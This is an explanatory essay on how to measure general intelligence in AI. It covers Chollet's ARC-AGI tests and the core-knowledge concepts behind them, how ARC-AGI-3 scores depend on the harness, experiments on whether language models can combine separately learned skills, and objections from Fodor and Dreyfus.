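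Testing the same ability in two formats is a good way to detect failures caused by something other than that ability. If a system solves puzzles described in words but fails the same puzzles shown as pictures, its reasoning is probably not at fault. The method is imperfect because a description in words can tell the system which features of the pattern matter, and identifying them is part of solving the puzzle.

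Tools raise the same problem for memory, because a system that can search may not need to remember. The AGI Score generally forbids tools in memory tests but allows search on questions about current affairs, while DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would test each system with its built-in tools. An agent that writes everything down in a file and looks it up later could therefore fail the AGI Score's memory test and pass DeepMind's. Both results would be correct, because "has long-term memory" means something different in each. The two very different scores that ARC Prize reported for Astra show that the rest of the harness can matter as much.

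Even with the format and the tools fixed, a tester has to decide how reliable a system must be to count as having an ability. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and the tester then asks every question five times. If the model always fails the same few questions, it will still get 97% of them right all five times. If instead it has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, it will get only about 86% right all five times.

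A score of 97% can come from a system with a few fixed gaps or from one that may make a mistake on any question. A tester who asks each question several times, in slightly different words, can tell the two apart.

The pass marks in the AGI Score are a weak test of consistency. To pass on common sense, a system needs to exceed 85% on one benchmark and 80% on another, and it could do so while giving different answers to the same question on different days. A stricter rule would need a comparison with humans, because people also make careless mistakes on easy questions. Burnell and colleagues' protocol could provide that comparison if the people in the sample answered each question, and its variants, several times.

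## ARC-AGI: a test restricted to a few innate concepts

The AGI Score and DeepMind's profile list abilities that a system must show. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead proposes a short list of only the concepts that a test-taker needs in advance. Infants seem to have these concepts. Each puzzle in his test combines them in a new way, so the short list allows an unlimited supply of puzzles, much as in the Piaget-MacGyver Room.

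### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet, then at Google, argued that developers can make a system good at almost any chosen game without making it good at learning, by giving it enough training data or writing enough knowledge into the program. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned it with abilities that also serve for other things. A chess program's skill may instead come from its designers' intelligence. Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to those tasks.

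If we leave out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula is the average over tasks of

GD / (P + E)

GD is generalization difficulty, the extent to which a task requires a system to go beyond its past experience. P is how much of the solution the system's prior knowledge supplies, and E is how much its experience supplies. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. If the first needs E = 0.2 and the second needs E = 0.5, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1.

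These quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they can't be calculated exactly. Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI. It keeps P and E roughly constant by assuming that all test-takers know the same few concepts and giving them the same few examples.

Chollet also restricted the tasks to those that matter to people, because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of thumb. He regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, so even a perfect test of it would need a chosen threshold to give a yes-or-no result.

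*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions his definition. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it.

### What infants seem to know

Chollet took his concepts from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed. He describes four systems:

- **Objects** move as connected wholes, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
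- **Agents** have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Number** covers small quantities, which people can compare, add and subtract.
- **Geometry** covers distance, direction, and being inside or outside something.

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, since they tend to look longer at what surprises them. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, they looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had assumed the visible ends belonged to one object. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, and added a second doll behind the screen while they watched. When the screen dropped, they looked longer at one doll than at two. Amanda Woodward (1998) found that infants who had watched a hand reach repeatedly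 for one of two toys looked longer when it reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in a new place.

The evidence for geometry comes from slightly older children. In 1994 Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, then turned toddlers round until they were disoriented. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same shape, about equally often, even when one wall was a different colour.

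These results show that the concepts appear early, but not that they are innate. Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the rod experiment with newborns in 1990 and found the opposite preference, which suggests that infants may develop the expectation in their first months. Looking times are also hard to interpret, because infants may be responding to what is new or familiar without expecting anything.

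Chollet accepted that the exact nature of innate knowledge was an open problem, and his colleagues now use a weaker standard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* counts concepts that are "either present at birth or acquired very early". In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues say that children typically acquire them before age four. This standard is enough for a fair comparison, because every adult has the concepts, but not for identifying cognitive primitives, since a three-year-old may have built a concept from simpler ones. The list also changes with the test. Chollet's 2019 list included number, which the ARC-AGI-3 list replaces with basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing.

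### Solving a puzzle

In the first two versions of the test, a puzzle consists of about three examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker sees one more input and has to produce its output exactly. Here is a small invented puzzle, in which R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell:

```
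             Input         Output

Example 1    R . . . B     . . . R B
             R . . . B     . . . R B
             . . . . B     . . . . B

Example 2    . R R . .     . . . . .
             . . . . .     . R R . .
             B B B B B     B B B B B

Test         B . . . .     ?
             B . . R R
             B . . . R
```

1. **Find the objects.** Each grid has a red shape and a blue wall.
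2. **Compare input and output.** In example 1 the wall stays where it is and the red shape moves three cells to the right. The rule could be "move red three cells right", "move red right until it hits something" or "move red towards blue until they touch".
3. **Eliminate rules.** In example 2 the red shape moves one cell down, so only the rule about moving towards blue fits both examples.
4. **Apply the rule.** In the test the wall is on the left, so the red shape moves two cells left:

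```
B . . . .
B R R . .
B . R . .
```

Both examples also fit a rule in which each red cell slides towards the wall separately. Under that rule, the lowest red cell in the test would slide one cell further and change the shape. People rarely consider this because they expect objects to move as connected wholes. A learner without that expectation would need another example to rule it out, which is why Chollet thinks a comparison is unfair if the test-takers have different prior knowledge.

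### Searching a fixed library

A program can solve these puzzles with a library of operations, such as finding objects, selecting one by colour, sliding it until it touches another, reflecting it or recolouring it. The program tries sequences of operations until one turns every example input into its output, then applies that sequence to the test input. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 sequences of two steps, a million of three and 100 million of four, so a program that searches without guidance can only find short solutions.

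The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles this way, according to ARC Prize's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Similar programs dominated for the next three years. When one of them failed, either the library lacked an operation or the solution was too long to find. Michael Hodel later separated these explanations by writing a library of well over a hundred operations and then hand-writing a program for each of the 400 public training puzzles. A finite library can therefore express solutions to those 400 puzzles, but Hodel had seen the puzzles before he chose the operations. Chollet deliberately did not formally define the set of possible puzzles, so nobody can prove that a library is complete for ARC, as logicians can prove that a set of logic gates is complete.

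Later progress came mostly from systems without a fixed library. In 2024, networks that adjusted their weights to each puzzle's examples reached 53.5% on the private set. Chollet and colleagues describe a program by Eric Pang that adds new operations to its library as it works, and a network with only 76,000 parameters that learns each puzzle from scratch. That network solved 20% of an evaluation set, and the 2020 winner solved about the same share of the private set. So a hand-written set of discrete operations can solve ARC puzzles, but is probably not necessary.

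ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30 for the original. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. Commercial models soon scored much higher, but ARC Prize suspects this was partly due to practice on the format. ARC Prize's prompts give the grids as digits and name no colours, yet the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses for those digits. A model can also generate puzzles in this format, solve them, check its answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over, so new questions in the same format do little to stop models from practising for the test.

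### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the games test four components of what it calls agentic intelligence:

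- **Exploration:** acting to get information, for example by pressing each key to see what moves.
- **Modelling:** working out rules that predict what will happen next, for example that stepping on a certain tile rotates a shape.
- **Goal-setting:** deciding what to aim for, for example that the shape should match another one on the screen.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a series of moves that reaches the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

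Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected any level after the first that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs, which would suggest that the games were too similar. Every game needs all four components and yields one score, so a failure does not show which component was missing.

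The human baseline comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco. ARC Prize has published two different counts of them, 458 and 486. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold. The typical person solves far fewer. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of the 25 public games, and in that data people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of fourteen completed another.

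ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency. If the median person among those who completed a level took h actions and a system takes a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Because h excludes everyone who failed the level, a score of 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

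### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In March the best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored up to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. At its maximum reasoning setting in that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

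ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of recent models but not the harness used for each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter.

| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | Not stated |
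| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | Not stated |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% | Not stated |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores within two points of the leaders on the original puzzles but almost 100 points behind them on the games. All three tests assume much the same concepts, so lacking those concepts is unlikely to explain the difference. Weaker models may be unable to explore or set goals, may have practised less on similar games, or may lose too much information between moves.

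### What the harness gap means for "having" an ability

OpenAI found the loss of information in July, while investigating Sol's low score. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest text once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old text, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard one, so extra reasoning did not make up for the lost information.

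According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told OpenAI that it used one standard setup, with no provider-specific settings, to compare models fairly. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness for ranking models, but a weaker reason to use it for comparing them with people, because the people in the San Francisco tests remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness tests the four components together with a fifth ability, writing notes good enough to replace memory.

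Harnesses don't explain all the progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement from one model to the other.

A harness can also supply the ability itself. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and ARC Prize later tried it on others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses mostly measure their designers' work. Nvidia has since built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. The credit the model deserves depends on how much knowledge of such games Nvidia's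 engineers built into the harness.

The claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it holds. If any harness is allowed, the claim means almost nothing, because even an untrained network can carry out any computation with the right code around it. If none is allowed, no language model can play at all, because something has to show it the screen and send its moves. A sensible middle position is to count a harness as part of the system if its makers would use it unchanged for other tasks and it contains nothing specific to this one. The Provider Adapter seems to meet this standard, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. By this standard, the system OpenAI offers can learn unfamiliar games, and the model on its own does so less reliably. A checklist with one box for "learns unfamiliar games" cannot record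 this difference.

### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize still denies that a perfect score proves AGI. The games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The 2026 competition gives another reason for caution, because a system built for the contest scored well. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.6%, which is higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness, though on a different set of private games. Astra's results are better evidence of generality because Astra also does many other things.

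If a system gets a perfect score without being AGI, one explanation is that the list of components was incomplete. Exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning may be necessary for general intelligence, but people also cope with chance, other people, goals that nobody has defined, and projects that last for years. However, if testers add components whenever a system masters the existing ones, the list becomes as open-ended as the task batteries it was supposed to improve on.

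The other explanation is that AGI is close, or already here, and the criterion keeps moving. ARC Prize says it targets the remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, which it calls a moving target by definition. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". ARC Prize also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but Astra overtook them within six months of the launch. In 2019 Chollet had a good answer to the complaint about moving goalposts, which was that earlier successes, such as chess programs, showed skill and not the ability to acquire it. That answer does not work as well for ARC-AGI-3, because he helped design it to measure how efficiently a system learns.

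In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that criterion, testers can keep writing tasks that are harder for AI without raising the standard. But ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Few people could pass such tests, so a system that failed them might still match a human adult. The tests would therefore suit a more demanding definition of AGI.

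To decide between the two explanations, testers could look for tasks that most adults manage at the first attempt but that Astra fails in a general harness that preserves its memory. If they keep finding such tasks, the list was incomplete. If Astra fails only tasks that most people also fail, it has met the human standard, at least for the kinds of tasks they tried. An obvious place to start is Astra's inability to retain what it learns after a session ends, which ARC-AGI-3 cannot detect because each game is over within a single run.

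## Whether a system that has the parts can combine them

ARC-AGI-3 tests several abilities at once, whereas a fixed list tests each one separately. If the combination premise is false, a system could get full marks on such a list and still be unable to use the abilities together.

### The arithmetic of combining

Ten abilities form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs (2^10 = 1,024 sets, minus the empty set and the ten sets with one member). If order and repetition count, a ten-step task that could use any of the ten abilities at each step has ten billion possible sequences. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues from this kind of growth that a general system cannot learn composite tasks one at a time, and has to learn basic skills and how to combine them. For the same reason, testers cannot check composite tasks one at a time.

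Long tasks also require each step to be very reliable. If a system gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

Errors are often not independent, and how they are related affects how many tasks a system completes. If a system gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time when doing the whole task, it will complete between 50% and 95% of such tasks. It completes 95% if it fails every step on one task in twenty and makes no mistakes on the others. It completes 50% if no task contains more than one error, because each of the ten steps then fails on a different 5% of tasks.

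GPT-6 Astra does better on long tasks than it would if its errors were independent. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about seventy minutes. If its risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute, its success rate would fall to 50% at about 3.6 hours, but it reaches 50% at about twelve hours. Some tasks may be too hard for Astra whatever their length, and it may correct many of its mistakes on the others. In the ten-step example, a system that corrects half its errors completes 78% of the tasks instead of 60%, and one that corrects nine in ten completes 95%.

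A step can also be less reliable inside a task than alone. The limits of 50% and 95% then no longer apply, and a system that performs every step perfectly in separate tests could fail every combined task. This is the possibility that threatens the combination premise, and testing the steps separately cannot rule it out.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, proved a limit on how much can go wrong:

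Pr(combined task fails) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and C measures how poorly the single-step questions cover the situations that arise in the combined task. C is at least the number of steps, provided the system has some chance of reaching each step without a mistake. With ten steps, ideal coverage and a 5% error rate, the limit is 50%, as above. If a situation arises once in every combined task but makes up only 1% of the single-step questions, C is at least 100 and the limit is at least 500%, which is uninformative.

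Some situations never arise in single steps, such as having to choose among several steps that are all ready or combine results from separate lines of work. When a task includes such situations, no finite C exists, and a system can score perfectly on single steps and still fail completely. He et al. derived the formula for training data, but the same mathematics applies if ε comes from a test.

### Early measurements

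In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family questions that combine two facts, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born, and also asked each half separately. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose halves it answers correctly. The gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew. Larger models answered more of the separate questions correctly but were no better at combining two facts. The gap narrowed when a model wrote out the intermediate question and its answer first.

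Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied longer chains of steps in *Faith and Fate* (2023). Multiplying large numbers requires only single-digit multiplication, addition and carrying, but GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. GPT-3 did not learn to solve larger problems even after the researchers trained it on many small ones. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen. Newer models write out many more steps and can run a calculator program, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

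*Skill-Mix*, which Dingli Yu and colleagues published in the same year, reported more encouraging results. A model had to write a few sentences on a topic such as sewing while using several language skills at once, such as metaphor and self-serving bias. About 100 skills give more than 75 million sets of five. Most of these sets are unlikely to have an example on the internet for every topic, so a model that combines a random set is probably not copying one. GPT-4 sometimes combined five skills successfully.

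The skills in *Skill-Mix* can appear in the same sentence without depending on one another, whereas later steps of a multiplication need the results of earlier ones. A system could easily be good at the first kind of combination and bad at the second.

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal predicted how the first kind of combining would improve. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarizes their theory: a model with ten times as many parameters can combine twice as many skills at once, equally well. Going from five skills to forty would take three doublings, which would require a model a thousand times larger. If this is right, the ability to combine skills grows with model size, and there is no threshold at which a model acquires it.

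### Training the parts and testing the whole

Later experiments control what a model has practised. Most use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to them.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on pairs of mathematical skills separately and then tested it on problems that needed both. In one pair, it practised finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

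x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)
x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

where the answer is x² + 1. Training often raised the separate scores above 69%, but most combined scores rose by about six points or less, and the score for this pair did not rise at all.

Some of the failures have explanations other than an inability to combine skills. The model's score on one component, a pattern-matching problem, rose only from 6% to 22%, so it had not mastered that part. In the polynomial example, a student who knows both skills still has to notice that a polynomial's factors behave like a whole number's prime factors. Noticing this could be combining, or it could be a third ability, analogy, that the training left out. Sun and colleagues also found gains of 7.5 and 15 points for their two best pairs. These gains mostly shrank when they replaced one skill with a similar one.

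Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that *OMEGA* failed to teach combining because its training never rewarded it. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, 25 functions that rearrange or edit strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers then hid the definitions and gave copies of the model different practice. One copy practised single functions and another practised pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They tested both on functions that neither had met in this second stage. The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right, which gives the prediction in the second column:

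| Functions to combine | If errors were independent | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | below 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | near zero | about 30% |
| 4 | 66% | near zero | about 15% |

The model that had only the parts did far worse than independent errors would predict. Practice on pairs helped with longer chains too, although the model never came close to the prediction. Reinforcement learning also mattered, since a copy that learned by imitating correct solutions to the same pairs got only 15% of new pairs right.

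*Composition-RL* (2026) found the same pattern with mathematics problems. It joined problems in pairs by making the answer to the first an input to the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% in the smallest of four models and from 58% to 78% in the largest.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates an ability to combine parts or brings out one that was already there. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers, either by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that had seen both methods chose the right one for each problem and scored at least 95%. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. The training helped models apply methods they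 already knew to longer problems, but the researchers never saw it produce a new method. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, however, reports that a model first trained only on primitive symbol-rewriting steps built new strategies from them during reinforcement learning. It then solved problems that it had rarely solved before this training even when given many more attempts.

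A test of the separate skills before training would have poorly predicted the combined scores. This is true whether training creates the ability to combine skills or brings out an ability the system already had, so testers do not need to settle which it does.

### Which kinds of combination are hard

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice on tasks with data structures, which are ways of organizing information, such as lists and trees. A single-step task might insert one number into a list, and a combined task might insert, delete and insert again. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Practice on single steps improved those steps but barely improved the combined tasks, whereas practice on combined tasks improved both. The difference was largest when the model had to follow separate branches and merge the results. It was nearly perfect on the single steps, but after practising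 only those, its score on the longer combined tasks fell to almost zero. A small pilot study of models calling software functions found a similar pattern.

Combined practice helps with the parts because a system that rarely fails the whole task must also rarely fail the first step, if a mistake there always ruins the final answer. Passing a combined test is therefore good evidence that a system has at least some of the parts, but passing separate tests of the parts is only weak evidence that it can do the whole task. A tester with limited time should start with combined tasks and use separate tests to find out why a system failed them, whereas a fixed list of primitives starts with the separate tests.

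The arrangement of the parts matters even when the parts are the same. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, where players combine given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on games with three or four numbers. In one experiment, they removed every game whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer form built from it. The model still learned to produce those forms, which is good evidence that it was combining the parts.

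However, the models found some arrangements much harder than others. These are the shares of answers that were correct when the final operation was a division of four numbers into two groups:

| Shape of the answer | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| One number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

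An answer such as A/(B − C/D) is hard because the model has to write the first division sign before it has worked out the denominator. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. All three shapes use the same four operations, so a test of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division would not detect the difference between them.

### The same skill, learned twice

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study from November, told each model which skills to use and in what order, so the models did not have to choose what to combine. Each skill was a small block of learned numbers placed in front of the input, and the model stayed unchanged. One skill moved the first digit of a string to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328.

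When models had to apply two skills in a single call, their average success rate was no higher than 7.6% for any model and task. When they applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in another call, they succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time. Models failed in a single call even when they had both skills. In one test, they scored 100% on every skill alone but 0.3% on the typical pair combined.

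The researchers then trained skills alongside particular partner blocks, and the typical combined score rose to 98.0% in one model and 95.3% in another. When they replaced the partner blocks with newly trained blocks for the same operations, the combined scores fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone. Two blocks that pass the same test of a skill may therefore not be interchangeable, so passing a test on the list does not show how well a skill will combine with others.

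This result has limits. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters, and companies do not usually build their products from separately trained blocks like these. When the largest model instead read written descriptions of two skills that edited different fields of a record, it nearly matched its two-call score on 16 of 18 pairs, whereas the learned blocks interfered with each other on all 18. Most importantly, writing down the intermediate result fixed nearly all the failures, and current reasoning models do this often.

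A harness can make a system write down intermediate results and divide its work. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested a harness that keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes programs that pass short pieces of the text to other calls of the model, so each call gets a familiar kind of input even if the whole task is new. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, its performance on the long tasks closely followed its performance on the short ones. Without a harness, it often improved more on the short tasks than on the long ones. The harness also helped the model transfer a method from one subject to another, such as from comparing writing styles to finding similar mathematics problems. In such a system, the model learns how to divide the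 work and the software combines the results.

Nobody appears to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on both separate abilities and the same abilities combined. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra in their harness only as a reference point. Developers train such models on many tasks that already combine skills, and the experiments suggest that this is the kind of training that works. Astra also does well on the later levels of ARC-AGI-3, which combine rules from earlier levels. It may therefore combine abilities well, but if so, that is probably because it practised combining them, and another system with the same separate abilities might not be able to combine them as well.

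### Fodor: no separable parts

The experiments assume that a mind has parts to combine. Jerry Fodor doubted this for the most important kinds of thinking. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued as follows:

1. Perception is modular. Each perceptual system works on its own limited information and ignores most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them.
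2. Deciding what to believe is not like this. Any fact might turn out to be relevant to any question, and how well the evidence supports a belief depends on everything else the person believes.
3. A process that depends on everything a person knows cannot be divided into parts that each work on limited information.

If so, the central part of intelligence has no separable components for testers to check.

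The first premise is disputed, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The second is plausible for science, which Fodor uses as his model for all belief. Astronomers, for example, can learn from an unexpected result in chemistry. But in everyday life people ignore a great deal of relevant information, and a test of human-level intelligence does not need to require more than people do.

The third premise is true of Fodor's modules but does not rule out a finite basis. A process can draw on everything and still use only a few operations. A transformer gives each earlier token i in its context window a relevance score sᵢ, turns the scores into weights

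wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

and takes a weighted mixture of the tokens' contents. It repeats this operation many times, with different learned scores. Anything in the window can affect the result, and nobody has to write a rule about what is relevant. Language models therefore show that sensitivity to context does not require an unlimited set of basic operations.

The overlap between a model's skills also supports Fodor. Developers train one network on everything instead of building separate parts for reasoning and knowledge and then joining them. When researchers strengthened one step inside a model, such as going to the nearest city, other steps usually changed too. If reasoning draws on all of a system's knowledge, a test of reasoning is partly a test of knowledge. Fodor's argument is therefore weak against the existence premise but much stronger against the measurement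 premise.

Fodor believed that thoughts are built by combining reusable concepts, but that the process of weighing thoughts does not divide into separate abilities. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They doubted that neural networks could explain this unless the networks implemented a symbol system.

### Dreyfus: the background and the expert

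The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, starting from skills:

1. Skilled behaviour depends on a background of habits, bodily abilities and social understanding. We know how to sit on a kitchen chair, a deck chair or a dentist's chair, and when it would be rude to sit at all.
2. This background is not a set of facts and rules. A rule needs further rules to say when it applies, and those need more rules in turn.
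3. A theory that builds intelligence from explicit elements has to write the background down.

It follows that no such theory can succeed.

The first two premises have held up well. Programmers who tried to write down common sense never finished, and language models acquired much of it from text without anyone stating the rules. This is evidence against the kind of symbolic AI that Dreyfus attacked, but not against every finite list, because the third premise rests on a confusion between mechanisms and what they learn. A short list of mechanisms can produce a background that nobody could list, just as Soar and ACT-R have few mechanisms and acquire a large amount of knowledge.

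The objection is more serious for a test. Testers can't check the background item by item if nobody can list it, so a system might pass every test while missing something that no tester thought to ask about. Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks than about symbolic AI, but he thought that a network without a human body and human needs would probably not generalize as people do. Language models generalize in human ways more often than his view suggests, at least in tasks they can do through text, but those tasks provide little evidence about bodily skills.

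Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued that an expert sees what to do, rather than following a beginner's rules faster. To illustrate this, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. If experts no longer use the beginner's steps, we learn little about expert skill by testing those steps.

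The experiment involved one player, and its result is compatible with finer parts that do not compete with addition, such as recognizing familiar positions. Cognitive architectures can also explain the result, since practice can merge several rules into one. But a merged skill may no longer need the separate abilities it grew from, so a system could have the skill without being able to demonstrate those abilities.

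Roitblat (2025) similarly argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that many real problems come without a clear goal or a set of permitted moves, so a generally intelligent system has to create its own moves, and no explicit list of moves can describe it. The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because a finite set of operations can construct new ones, as a universal machine does when it writes and runs a program.

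Roitblat gives the example of a chessboard with two opposite corners removed and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement, but someone with insight would notice that each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour, so the task is impossible. As with longer lists of digits, a larger board would help a tester tell the two methods apart. Roitblat thought that current models could not solve insight problems whose answers were not already known, but the Navier–Stokes proof that an OpenAI model generated in September 2026 is strong evidence against that.

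### Putting combination on the list

The best reply to all these difficulties is to add combining to the list as an ability in its own right. In Momennejad and Raileanu's terms, a basis already needs operators (C) as well as primitives (P), and a test that covers only P is incomplete.

If combining were an eleventh ability, a system would also need to combine it with the other ten, which would seem to require a twelfth, and so on. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895, in which someone who insists on writing down a rule of inference as another premise needs a further rule for using that premise. The regress stops if combining is something the system does to its other abilities, as a computer applies a function to its inputs.

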